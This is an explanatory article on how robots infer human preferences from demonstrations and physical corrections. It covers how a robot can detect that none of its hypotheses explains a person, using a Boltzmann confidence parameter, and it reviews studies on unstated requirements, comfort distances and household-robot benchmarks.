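# Robots that recognise when they cannot explain what a person wants and act cautiously

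## What does it mean for a robot to be unable to explain what a person wants?

A robot that works near people needs some estimate of what they want, which it usually gets by observing them. A person might guide a robot's arm through a task, push the arm while it moves, or walk across a room where a drone is flying. From a set of possible intentions that its designers fixed beforehand, the robot picks the one that best explains the person's behaviour. Sometimes what the person wants is not in the set, and a robot that still acts on the best match will be acting on a wrong estimate. Since about 2018, a small line of robotics research has tried to make robots detect this case so that they can slow down, disregard the input or ask the person.

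*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) starts with a robot arm carrying a cup over a kitchen table. The person beside it wants the cup to stay close to the tabletop but has never told the robot so. When the arm rides too high, she pushes down on it. The robot's sensors register the push, but the robot has no measure of distance to the table beyond a check that it does not collide with it. It can therefore detect that she has intervened but cannot represent why.

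A robot that cannot explain what a person wants may still draw a wrong conclusion about it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot's arm because it passes too close to her body. The robot does not measure its distance to people, but it does measure its distance to the table, which her push happens to change. It wrongly infers that she wants the arm nearer the table, and moves it there.

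### From behaviour to a cost function

To compare intentions, a robot first needs a way to score behaviour. Engineers build the score out of features, which are measurable aspects of a motion that somebody might care about. In their worked examples Bobu and colleagues gave the robot three, this time with the table among them. One is the sum of squared speeds along the path, a stand-in for efficiency. Another is the distance to the table, added up over every step. The last is a penalty for coming within a set radius of a laptop, which grows as the arm gets closer. Each feature Φ receives a weight θ, and the weighted sum is the cost function:

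$$C_\theta(\text{path}) = \theta_1\Phi_1 + \theta_2\Phi_2 + \theta_3\Phi_3$$

A lower cost is better. Many papers instead use a reward function, which is the cost function with its sign reversed. Somebody who cares only about keeping the cup low has the weights (0, 1, 0), and somebody who cares only about the laptop has (0, 0, 1). Each setting of the weights is one hypothesis about what the person wants, and together the settings form the robot's hypothesis space. For the demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues let each weight be 0, 0.5 or 1 and then rescaled every set of weights to the same length, which left nineteen distinct cost functions as the robot's entire hypothesis space.

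The weighted sum is still in use, though it may look dated next to current machine learning. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adopts it unchanged. There are now more ways to obtain the features. Engineers can write them by hand, a model can learn them from data, or a language model can propose them from a description of the task.

Ordinary planning starts from a cost function and works out what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and infers the cost function that would account for it. The behaviour may be a demonstration, in which a person guides the robot through the whole task, or a correction, a brief push while the robot carries out the task. A survey, *Modeling Human Behavior Part I* (2022), gives the usual reason for not simply copying the motion: a reward function describes desirable behaviour abstractly enough that it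 may carry over to a new environment. A copied path may no longer work once somebody moves an object such as a laptop. The inference is ambiguous, however, because different reward functions can produce identical behaviour. Doubling every weight, for instance, leaves the best path unchanged.

People are also not perfect optimisers, so the robot needs a model of how somebody with a given cost function actually behaves. The standard choice is the Boltzmann model, which borrows its form from statistical physics. It makes a person exponentially more likely to choose an action the lower its cost to them:

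$$P(u \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(u')}}$$

Here *u* is the action the person took, and the sum in the denominator runs over every action they could have taken (it becomes an integral when the actions are continuous). The probability of an action therefore depends on how its cost compares with the costs of the alternatives. The parameter β sets how strongly the person favours lower-cost actions. Take three possible pushes with costs 1, 2 and 3. At β = 0 the model gives each a probability of one third, so the person acts at random and their behaviour carries no information about what they want. At β = 1 the probabilities are roughly 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At β = 10 the push with cost 1 gets more than 99.99 per cent, and as β grows without limit the probability that the person chooses the lowest-cost action approaches 1.

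Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every prediction the same, so a value of β is meaningful only when the overall size of the weights is fixed. Bobu and colleagues therefore rescaled their weight vectors to length one.

### Which hypothesis, or any hypothesis?

A robot with this machinery can fail to pin down what a person wants in three quite different ways.

The robot may be unsure which hypothesis is right. Suppose the person guides the cup along a path that stays low and also keeps well clear of the laptop. A cost function for keeping the cup low and one for keeping it away from the laptop explain the path equally well. Another demonstration, on a table where the two wishes call for different paths, would show which is right. An underspecified feature causes the same kind of doubt. In Merker and colleagues' example, a person concentrates on holding the cup upright and passes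 the laptop at varying distances. The robot can measure the distance to the laptop, but it cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to it or was just busy with the cup. In both cases, the hypothesis space contains the right weights.

Or the person may act noisily, because a seven-jointed arm is awkward to guide and hands wobble. When Bobu and colleagues recorded a real person who tried to keep the cup near the table, the path was not mathematically optimal, but the correct cost function explained it better than the others did. The Boltzmann model can account for this noise with a moderate β, and further demonstrations can average it out.

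The remaining possibility, called misspecification, is that none of the robot's hypotheses is right. For this case the same researchers used a simulated demonstration that kept the cup away from the person's body, a consideration absent from the robot's three features. An optimiser had computed the path, and it was perfect for its purpose, but it looked like a poor attempt at every one of the robot's nineteen cost functions. Misspecification is easy to confuse with noise because someone who flawlessly pursues a goal the robot doesn't know can look erratic, just like someone who clumsily pursues a goal it does know.

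A hypothesis space can be misspecified even when it is infinite. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the weights can be any two real numbers. The robot has three possible actions with feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a person orders the middle one. If *s* is the sum of the two weights, the rewards of the three actions are −*s*, 0 and *s*. The last action is best if *s* is positive, the first is best if *s* is negative, and all three tie if *s* is zero. The middle action is never the single best, so a robot that acts on its best estimate of the weights will never settle on it, however often the person repeats the order. Similarly, a robot can have the cup's height as a feature and still be unable to represent what a person wants. If height enters the cost as a simple weighted distance, then, other things being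 equal, the robot can suppose that she wants the cup as low as possible or as high as possible, but not that she wants it about thirty centimetres up.

### Why the probabilities cannot reveal the gap

The obvious safeguard is to have the robot keep track of its uncertainty. In Bayesian versions of inverse reinforcement learning the robot holds a probability for every hypothesis and updates them all after each action:

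$$P(\theta \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(u \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

This calculation handles doubt about which hypothesis is right very well, but it cannot represent the possibility that all of them are wrong, because the denominator forces their probabilities to sum to one.

In a made-up example, a robot considers two hypotheses about what a person wants, "low over the table" and "clear of the laptop", and starts with even odds. If the person gives a push that has probability 0.5 under the table hypothesis and 0.05 under the laptop hypothesis, the robot updates to 91 per cent for the table hypothesis. If the probabilities are instead 0.0005 and 0.00005, the robot still arrives at 91 per cent, because the ratio is unchanged. In the second case, both hypotheses implied that the person would almost certainly do something else, but that information is lost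 when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. A fifty-fifty result is also ambiguous, because it can occur when both hypotheses fit well or when neither fits at all.

Statisticians also face this problem. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out that an idealised Bayesian agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, even though the scientist who built it does not believe this. They argue that comparing the probabilities of candidate models does not show what is wrong with them, and recommend checking the fitted model against the data. Their first model of how income relates to voting in the American states gave income the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong, and that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in Mississippi than in Connecticut.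 They used the poor fit as a reason to build a better model, and never calculated the probability that any of their models was true.

A robot that a person is pushing needs a version of that check that runs automatically and within moments. Testing whether any hypothesis predicts the person better than random movement would is more useful than looking for small probabilities, because when a person can push in thousands of ways, every push is improbable. The Boltzmann model already includes random movement, at β = 0. If the robot estimates β along with the weights, instead of using a fixed value chosen by its designers, a low β for every hypothesis can indicate that none of them explains the person, a possibility the ordinary update leaves out.

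### Why a longer list does not remove the problem

Another option is to give the robot more features. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that lacked some of the features a person cared about overrode that person's orders more often than it should have, whereas superfluous features made it more obedient. They concluded that designers who want a robot to err towards obedience should prefer the more complex model. But the robot with superfluous features also had all the right ones. The result therefore supports including many features, but it doesn't help when a person cares about something nobody thought to include.

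Such requirements will keep turning up because, as Bobu and colleagues note, the designer of a household robot may not know how its eventual owner wants it to treat the things in her home. If she guides it to be gentle with fragile objects and it has no model of fragility, no combination of distances and speeds will represent what she wants. They insist that learned models have this problem as well as hand-written features, because a learned model can also miss the motive behind some human action. Language models make it much easier to draw up a decent list of features, but they have not solved the problem. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) accepts features from a language model but still assumes that a set of candidates is available before the learning starts.

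The robot could instead extend its model as a person corrects it, but Bobu and colleagues observed in 2018 that one correction, a single push, is a tiny training set compared with all the features that might be missing. A model that changes to accommodate each new input is liable to overfit to the latest one, even if that input was an accident.

A long list of features also causes problems. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* considers every subset of features that a person might have neglected, and each added feature doubles the number of subsets, so ten features give 1,024 and thirty give over a billion. Merker and colleagues therefore filter the list down to what the task plausibly involves. They also do this because asking about many features at once tires people and makes their answers worse.

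A richer hypothesis space makes the failure harder to detect. With enough features and weights, some combination will fit almost any single push, including one that the person made for a reason the robot cannot represent. In *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, a short summary of the work, Bobu (2020) calls this its greatest drawback. More input helps if it is varied, because a wrong hypothesis that accounts for one push is unlikely to account for twenty made in different situations. Bobu leaves open how much input would be enough. Enlarging the space therefore makes misspecification rarer but increases the evidence the robot needs to notice it, which is a problem because the robot has to respond to the push it has just received.

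### Where the idea came from

The obedience paper of 2017 had already looked for early signs that a robot was missing features. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) was the first to use β for this purpose, in predicting the paths of walking people for a small drone that had to fly around them. Researchers had traditionally read β as the person's rationality, but this paper read it as "model confidence", a live measure of how well the robot's own model describes the person. Somebody who steps around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, and seems irrational only to a drone that is unaware of the spill. Later that year, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* extended the idea to physical corrections, where the danger is unintended learning, a change in the robot's estimate that the person never meant to cause.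 The 2020 paper then gave a general treatment for tasks in which person and robot move the same arm, added demonstrations, and called the quantity situational confidence. Bajcsy, Fisac and Anca Dragan, all then at Berkeley, co-wrote all three papers, and Dragan also co-wrote the one on obedience, so the founding results come from one close group. Merker and colleagues still list the approach in their 2026 review of ways to learn from imperfect teaching, next to newer methods that look for underspecified features.

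## Which requirements do people leave unstated, and why?

Someone who asks a robot to carry a cup across the kitchen probably won't mention that she also wants it to keep clear of her and her laptop. A robot can miss such a requirement for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

### What the robot is missing

Sometimes the robot has no feature for the requirement, as with fragility in the example from Bobu and colleagues, or distance to a person's body in their 2018 paper. More demonstrations do not fix this, because the robot has no weight to adjust for a missing feature.

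In other cases the robot represents the feature, but the demonstrations reveal too little about it. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own β, which measures how consistently the person attended to that feature. The robot can then learn from a demonstration only the product of a feature's β and its weight. If the person forgot about the laptop while she guided the cup, the β for laptop distance is close to zero, and a large weight predicts the same paths as a weight of zero. Even a careful teacher could not have shown what she wanted if the laptop stood at the far edge of the table every time, because no path would have come near it.

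An instruction can also omit something that people take for granted. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to put a cloth into a drawer. A person who found that the cloth was dirty would wash it first, but a robot that follows the instruction literally would put it away dirty. The robot has only the instruction to interpret, not the person's behaviour, so it has to infer the requirement from general knowledge of how people run a home.

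Finally, the person may be reacting to something the robot has not detected, like the coffee spill in the drone study by Fisac and colleagues. The drone could have a correct rule that people avoid wet floors and still predict the person's path wrongly, because it hasn't detected that this floor is wet. It cannot distinguish the spill from a missing feature using the path alone, since in both cases none of its hypotheses explains what the person did. But if it responds by learning that the person prefers the left side of the corridor, it will keep applying that preference after somebody has mopped the floor.

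A robot can also have two of these problems at once. For example, it may lack the rule about dirty cloths, and its camera may miss the stain.

### What the requirements are about

The unstated requirements can also be grouped by subject. Experiments with robot arms mostly test care of objects, such as keeping away from a laptop, perhaps because a laptop is easy to put on a table and the distance to it is easy to measure. Bodily safety comes up when the arm passes too close to somebody. Household habits include washing a cloth before putting it away, and perhaps carrying cups low.

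Privacy is harder to turn into a feature. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to forward an email thread to a new supplier and expects it to remove the internal comments on pricing first. This requirement depends on who is allowed to see what, which a robot cannot compute by adding up distances along a path. A household robot with a camera will encounter many such cases.

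Comfort with a robot's speed and distance is the best measured of the five, because researchers can put a robot in a corridor and ask people how they feel.

### How close and how fast?

In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 volunteers walk along a hallway 3.2 metres wide while a small wheeled robot approached and steered past them. Half met it at 1.4 metres per second, about walking pace, and half at 2.8. Each person met the robot five times and rated every encounter from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable). The mean rating was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher. The significance test treats the 158 usable encounters as independent, although they came from only 32 people, so the p-value of under 0.001 overstates how certain the difference is.

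Comfort also rose with the smallest gap between person and robot, steeply at around half a metre and more slowly after that. Comfort was most closely associated with the projected time to collision, which is how soon the two would have hit each other if both had kept going. None of these associations was strong. Jafari and colleagues combined six measures to predict whether a person was comfortable, meaning a rating of 4 or 5. Their predictor was right in 96 of 145 encounters, one more than if it had guessed "comfortable" every time. It separated better encounters from worse ones to some extent, but the researchers tested it on the same data they had used to build it.

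*CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026) measured how close people were comfortable letting a robot come. A humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walked towards 41 seated participants at 0.4 metres per second, and they pressed a mouse button when it reached the limit of their comfort. With its arms at its sides, the robot came to rest an average of 62 centimetres away in one room and 66 in another. With its arms stretched out in front, the average was about 98 centimetres in both rooms. People varied a great deal, and to stop far enough away for 80 per cent of them, the robot would have had to halt at 88 centimetres with its arms down and at 147 with them out.

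But these distances run from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair. The outstretched arms reached 45 centimetres in front of the robot's chest, and people kept the robot only 31 to 36 centimetres further away, so its hands ended up closer to them than its chest had been with the arms down. Much of the effect could therefore come from the arms' reach, and Gao and colleagues accept that their design cannot separate this from any other effect of stretching them out. Their comparison of rooms may matter more for robots that learn from corrections. Participants rated the robot's approach as slightly less comfortable in a room half as wide as the other, but they did not stop it detectably sooner, so a robot that learned only from people's interventions would have missed that discomfort.

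*Look Further* (2026) describes a pilot study for a delivery robot in residential buildings, with ten participants and a hidden operator. The robot started in the middle of a corridor and moved to one side as it approached a person. People found it uncomfortably close when it moved aside at six metres, and some found it confusing at ten, so the developers settled on eight.

The three distances are compatible because half a metre is the gap in passing, a metre is the limit of a head-on approach, and eight metres is the point at which the robot should start to react. But a robot with a single feature for "distance to the nearest person" could not represent all three. Eight metres is also a best value in the middle of a range, which raises the same problem as the cup that should be about thirty centimetres up. The distances may not apply to everyone, because nobody in the two larger studies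 was over 44 and many household robots are meant for elderly people.

### Why people do not say

A resident would probably not think to tell a delivery robot to move aside at eight metres. Even the developers had to try several distances on people before they found one that worked. People may notice a preference like this only when something violates it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that such preferences are easy to forget because our surroundings already satisfy them. For example, someone whose vases have never been in danger has no reason to think about them. A full specification would also have to list everything the robot should leave alone, which would take far longer than describing the task.

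People leave other requirements unstated because they seem too obvious to mention. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter note that speakers rely on shared context and expect listeners to fill in the rest. If a manager asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space, she doesn't add that he should keep the only copy of a current project, and he might be offended if she did.

People also leave requirements unstated because conveying them takes effort. Merker and colleagues point out that it is difficult to attend to several things at once while demonstrating a task, so some get less attention than others. The person could afterwards describe whatever her demonstration left out, but that takes more time, and she would first have to notice the omission.

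Why a person left a requirement unstated affects whether asking about it will help. Someone who was busy with the cup and didn't mention the laptop can easily answer a question about it. So can someone who thought the answer was obvious, though the question may irritate her. Someone who has never noticed her own preference may not be able to answer until she sees the robot act against it.

### What an intact vase reveals

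If people don't mention what is already as they want it, a robot might learn those preferences from the state of its surroundings. Shah and colleagues imagine Alice, who sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to tell it about the vase in the way. The robot can see that the vase is intact, even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she did not care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now.

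Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that works from a single snapshot of the room. For a given set of weights θ, it considers every history that could have led to the present state *s*₀ and adds up their probabilities:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

The probability of each history comes from a Boltzmann-style model of Alice's choices and the rules for how the room changes. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the present state most probable. It then adds the resulting reward function to the one Alice specified, so the robot heads for the door and avoids the vase.

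Suppose a careless person breaks the vase on half of her trips across the room, and a careful person never does. After one trip, the vase is twice as likely to be intact if the person is careful than if she is careless. After ten trips, it is 1,024 times as likely. If the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, both kinds of people leave it whole, so the robot learns nothing from seeing it intact.

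Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds, against robots that penalised changes to their surroundings. With the vase in the middle of the room, all these robots avoided it. The researchers then added a toy train that ran around a track. The robot that penalised every departure from the initial state immediately broke the train, because that kept it in the same place. Their algorithm put no weight on where the train was and a negative weight on breaking it, so the robot left it alone. In another world, where the robot had no task, the algorithm inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked.

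The algorithm failed when the vase was in the corner, far from Alice's route but on the robot's. It gave broken vases almost no weight, so the robot walked straight through the vase, while the cruder robots that penalised change went around it. The algorithm did better in this case when it was not given Alice's starting point, because it then had to account for routes on which she might have hit the vase.

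The result also depends on how long the robot assumes Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it has too little evidence about what she wants. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates how much she wants apples, since someone who wanted them a lot would have picked more than two in a hundred steps. One state can also have several explanations. When Alice had used up a battery to keep the train running, the algorithm inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries.

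*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a later attempt to treat all kinds of human feedback alike, includes the idea by counting the state of a room as a choice people have made among all its possible states. In a real home, the main obstacle is what the robot must know beforehand. Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand, including one for the number of broken vases, and gave the robot exact rules for how its world changes. They call these assumptions unrealistic. The method can provide evidence about a neglected feature only if the robot already has that feature, so a robot with no feature for breakage would learn nothing from an unbroken vase. Some preferences, such as how close people like a robot to come, also leave little trace in a room.

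### Do robots respect requirements that nobody stated?

The usual tests of household robots barely address unstated requirements. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) points out that they define success as a condition that must hold in a single state, so a robot can get full marks for putting a cup in the right place even if it bumps into somebody on the way. The paper proposes tasks that start from what people need, in the words they would use. Its sample task lists things that must never happen, such as a fire or the robot touching a person.

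Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called DynAfford around problems like the dirty cloth. They took simulated household tasks and, without changing the instructions, made an object unusable in about half of them. The cloth was dirty, the plate had food on it or the microwave was occupied. The scoring includes the unstated condition, so the cloth has to be clean as well as in the drawer. The best existing planner completed 19.4 per cent of 995 tasks in rooms that were new to it. Adding a module that checks whether an object is usable and, if it isn't, waits or cleans it raised the figure to 21.1 per cent.

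For tasks with unusable objects, the paper reports a much larger gain in success rate, from 6.15 to 27.69 per cent. A rule-based version that could read the true state of every object from the simulator reached 46.15 per cent, and the paper concludes that the main difficulty is seeing what state objects are in. That is plausible, although the robot still failed more than half of the tasks with this information. The three percentages match 4, 18 and 30 successes in 65 tasks, so they may come from a small subset.

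*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents a benchmark for what a robot does when requirements compete. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears, and the robot can either mop the floor or comfort her. Language models wrote the 8,707 household scenes, proposed the possible actions and labelled the value behind each one, and an image generator made the pictures. Ten vision-language models of the kind used in robotics then chose what to do. They tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and privacy ranked low. A resident who doesn't mention privacy therefore cannot count on a robot running one of these models to protect it.

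Stating the requirement did not help much. When Han and colleagues told the models to prioritise a value that conflicted with their default choice, the models picked a correct action 13 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for random guessing. Training a small model on the benchmark's own scenes raised its score in these cases from 18 to 78 per cent, so training can fix at least part of the failure. But language models invented the residents and their reactions, so a high score shows agreement with a language model's idea of privacy, which real residents may not share.

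Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested larger models, but on a simulated phone. They gave 16 models 205 simple requests, each with a hidden requirement that the model could discover by looking around. A model passed only if it met every criterion. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 per cent, though newer models have since overtaken it. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the score comes from deliberately hard cases and doesn't measure how often assistants go wrong in ordinary use.

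None of these three benchmarks puts a moving robot near a real person, so they can't measure how comfortable people are with a robot's speed and distance. The comfort studies used real people, but an operator or a fixed script controlled the robot, so they don't show whether a robot that plans its own movements would keep the distance people want without being told.

### What each gap demands of the robot

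When a robot cannot explain what somebody has just done, it does not know whether it lacks a relevant feature or the demonstrations neglected a feature it already has. If it lacks the feature, somebody has to write or teach it, and until then the robot can only recognise that it doesn't understand. If the demonstrations neglected the feature, the robot needs more varied evidence, because ten more demonstrations with the laptop in the same far corner add nothing. A question that directs the person's attention to the laptop is likely to be more useful.

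To meet requirements that people take for granted, a robot needs background knowledge. Language models have a great deal of it but do not reliably act on it. In the RobotValues study, even when models correctly recognised which value an action served, they followed a conflicting instruction only 16 to 29 per cent of the time. To detect a spill on the floor, the robot needs better sensing. If its camera cannot see the floor, a person's detour may be the only sign that something is there, and the robot can respond by avoiding the same spot.

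## How can a robot measure that none of its explanations fits?

A robot has to detect that none of its explanations fits before it can respond to a missing feature or an unseen spill. To detect this, Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β, the Boltzmann model's sharpness parameter, along with the weights of the cost function.

### Two unknowns in one update

The robot keeps a probability for every pair of weights θ and confidence β. Together these probabilities make up its joint belief, b(θ, β). When the person takes an action *u*, the robot updates all the pairs by Bayes' rule:

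$$b'(\theta,\beta)=\frac{P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)}{\sum_{\theta',\beta'}P(u\mid\theta',\beta')\,b(\theta',\beta')}$$

The probabilities still sum to one, so the robot cannot assign any probability to "something else entirely". But some pairs now have a low β, and these predict that the person will act almost at random, whatever she wants. When no hypothesis fits, probability moves to those pairs, which then serve as the missing option.

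In the Boltzmann formula, the β that best fits an action under a given cost function depends on how the action's cost compares with the costs of the person's alternatives. If her action cost less than the average alternative, the best β is above zero, and it rises as the action's cost gets closer to the lowest possible. If her action cost the average or more, the best β is zero. In effect, the best β shows whether the person did better than chance at the aim that the cost function describes.

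In the Boltzmann model, behaviour at a low β is nearly random, so a robot that estimates β also learns less from behaviour it cannot explain, even without a special rule for doing so.

β measures fit only because the weights have a fixed length. If the weights could be any size, the robot could account for a baffling action by shrinking them instead of lowering β, so β could stay high despite the poor fit. Fixing the length at one also lets the robot compare β across hypotheses.

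Even with the length fixed, β has no absolute meaning. If an engineer recorded the distance to the table in centimetres instead of metres, that feature would be a hundred times larger, and somebody who cared only about the table would get a β a hundred times smaller for the same behaviour. The threshold for a low β therefore depends on the features, and Bobu and colleagues advise designers to choose it by trying the method on a few simulated paths.

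The threshold, ε, is part of the alarm rule:

$$\text{for every } \theta:\quad \arg\max_{\beta}\; b'(\beta\mid\theta) < \epsilon$$

For each hypothesis, the robot finds the most probable β, assuming the hypothesis is true. If this value is below ε for every hypothesis, the robot treats the person's behaviour as unexplained. If this happens while the person and the robot are handling something together, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop and ask.

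### A worked example

Suppose that a robot considers two hypotheses, "stay low" and "avoid the laptop", and that the person can choose between three motions with these costs:

| | Motion A | Motion B | Motion C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the laptop | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The robot allows β to be 0.1 or 3 and gives each of the four pairs of hypothesis and β a probability of 25 per cent. The person makes motion C, perhaps because it keeps the cup away from her body, which none of the robot's features measures. C is a poor choice under both hypotheses. Mixing the hypotheses would not explain C either, because C scores worse than B for any combination of positive weights.

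If the designer has fixed β at 3, the probability of C is e⁻³/(1 + 2e⁻³), or about 0.045, under "stay low" and e⁻⁶/(1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.002, under "avoid the laptop". The robot compares the two and becomes 95 per cent sure that she wants the cup low. It would be just as sure if she had made motion A, the ideal motion for keeping the cup low. With β fixed, only the difference in a motion's cost between the two hypotheses matters, and both A and C have a cost 1 higher under "avoid the laptop" than under "stay low".

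If the robot estimates β, it arrives at a different result:

| Hypothesis | β | Probability of C | Belief after C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 0.1 | 0.322 | 48.0% |
| Avoid the laptop | 0.1 | 0.301 | 44.8% |
| Stay low | 3 | 0.045 | 6.8% |
| Avoid the laptop | 3 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

The two rows for "stay low" add up to 55 per cent, so the robot's odds are still close to even. The probability of the high β has fallen from 50 per cent to 7 per cent. Somebody who picked motions at random would make C a third of the time, and all four pairs give C a lower probability than that. The pairs with β = 0.1 are now the most probable because they are closest to random. Under both hypotheses the more probable β is 0.1, so any threshold between 0.1 and 3 sets off the alarm.

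After motion A, the same robot would be 77 per cent sure of "stay low" and would give the high β a probability of 58 per cent. The alarm would stay off, because 3 would be the more probable β under "stay low". The robot with a fixed β is 95 per cent sure after the same motion, so estimating β also slows learning from a perfect demonstration.

If the person makes motion C twice, the robot with a fixed β becomes 99.7 per cent sure of "stay low". The robot that estimates β stays at 54 per cent, and the probability of the high β drops to 1 per cent. But C is still slightly more probable under "stay low" at β = 0.1, so fifty repetitions would make this robot 97 per cent sure of "stay low" too. Its estimate of β would still be low, which is a sign that none of its explanations fits, so the robot has to check β as well as its most probable hypothesis.

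### What happened with real people

A real path has countless alternatives instead of two. Bobu and colleagues approximated them with 1,500 sample paths, each of which an optimiser had computed for a random set of weights. They combined their nineteen cost functions with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, which makes 171 pairs, and gave every pair the same starting probability. They ran the calculation after the demonstrations were over, so it did not have to be quick. (For pushes, which call for an immediate response, they derived a faster estimate.)

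The choice of sample paths matters because β depends on how the person's demonstration compares with them. Each of the 1,500 sample paths was close to optimal for some mixture of features, so the demonstration was compared with good alternatives. If the samples had been jerky random movements, almost any smooth path would have looked purposeful, and the robot would probably have been confident far too often. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot justify their sampling theoretically, but say it works well in practice.

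Twelve people took part. After practising with a seven-jointed arm, they guided it as it carried a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard to just above a table, past a laptop. The researchers told them what to prioritise. The robot always had the same three features for explaining their guidance: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop.

When participants tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations made the robot highly confident in the right cost function, because distance from the laptop was a feature it already knew. In one example from the paper, the most probable β was 100, the highest available. When the robot combined all twelve demonstrations, it became more certain that the laptop was what mattered, but the most probable β dropped to around 1 because two people had come too close to the laptop. A robot can therefore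 be quite sure what people are trying to do while recognising that they do it imperfectly.

The participants also had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. Its belief was spread almost evenly over all nineteen cost functions and concentrated on the lowest values of β. Combining all twelve demonstrations moved even more of the probability to those values. The same people had guided the arm well when avoiding the laptop, so clumsiness is an unlikely explanation.

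The method should give these results, although there is less evidence for the second. Bobu and colleagues show the robot's belief after one chosen demonstration and after all twelve together, but they don't count how many individual demonstrations gave low confidence. They also don't set a threshold and report how often the alarm would have gone off wrongly or failed to go off.

### Where the measurement went wrong

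The method failed when a feature the robot knew happened to vary with the one it lacked. The participants again kept the cup away from their bodies, but started from a different position. Some now chose a path that also stayed well clear of the laptop. The robot explained these paths with its laptop feature and had high confidence in that explanation, so the alarm rule would not have caught the mistake. Others took the shortest way around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and the robot correctly had low confidence in every hypothesis for those paths.

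Bobu writes in the short summary of this work that confidence was always low when the robot lacked the relevant feature, no matter how many demonstrations it received. The paths that avoided both the body and the laptop are an exception.

Bobu and colleagues consider the robot's conclusions reasonable even here, because it either finds another feature that gets the task done or has low confidence. But the substitute feature works only while the laptop and the person stay where they are. If somebody moves the laptop across the table, a robot that has learned to avoid laptops might carry the coffee past the person, and because it is confident, it has no reason to ask first.

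The other failure involved a feature that the robot did have. Participants had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot scored this by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every step. The path that scores best drops the cup to table height immediately and then moves it along just above the surface. Most people instead lowered it gradually, which is more natural. The robot treated this as noise, and after a single demonstration it weakly favoured several hypotheses without settling on the right one.

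More demonstrations largely fixed this second failure. With all twelve demonstrations, the robot identified the table as what mattered and had reasonably high confidence. They helped only partly in the case of the laptop and the body. The robot's confidence fell because the people who ignored the laptop had contradicted the laptop explanation, but it still favoured that explanation.

Even this partial repair worked only because some participants chose paths that separated the two features. If all twelve had swung wide of the laptop, combining their demonstrations would have made the robot more confident in the wrong rule. A household robot may have only one teacher, who does the task the same way every time. The robot could discover its mistake only if she repeated the task with the laptop somewhere else, which she has no reason to do unless the robot asks. Bobu and colleagues say more work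 is needed on how to ask for varied input.

### When almost anything fits

The worked example also shows why a large hypothesis space makes the alarm less reliable: a single irrelevant hypothesis can happen to fit the person's motion and hide the problem. Suppose the robot has a third hypothesis, "keep to the left", under which C has a cost of 0 and the other two motions have a cost of 1. The person does not care about left or right, and she makes motion C to protect her body, as before. The robot becomes 65 per cent sure that she wants the cup on the left. The high β ends up with a probability of 49 per cent instead of 7, and the alarm stays off.

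Bobu suggests that a robot could have several hypothesis spaces of differing richness and switch between them when β is low for every hypothesis. Starting with a small space would make failures easier to see, and the robot would need the extra data and computing time for a larger one only if the small one failed. But a richer space could also contain a wrong explanation that fits well. The robot would still have to test the new explanation on behaviour it had not used to find it, preferably with the objects rearranged. If "keep to the left" had fitted by accident, it should fit badly once the person was sitting on the left.

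### A wrong objective or a wrong model of the person?

A low β means that the Boltzmann model and the robot's cost functions together describe the person badly. Either could be wrong, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot determine which. In the table demonstrations, for example, people may have wanted to minimise the total distance to the table but done it badly, or they may instead have wanted a smooth movement that ended low.

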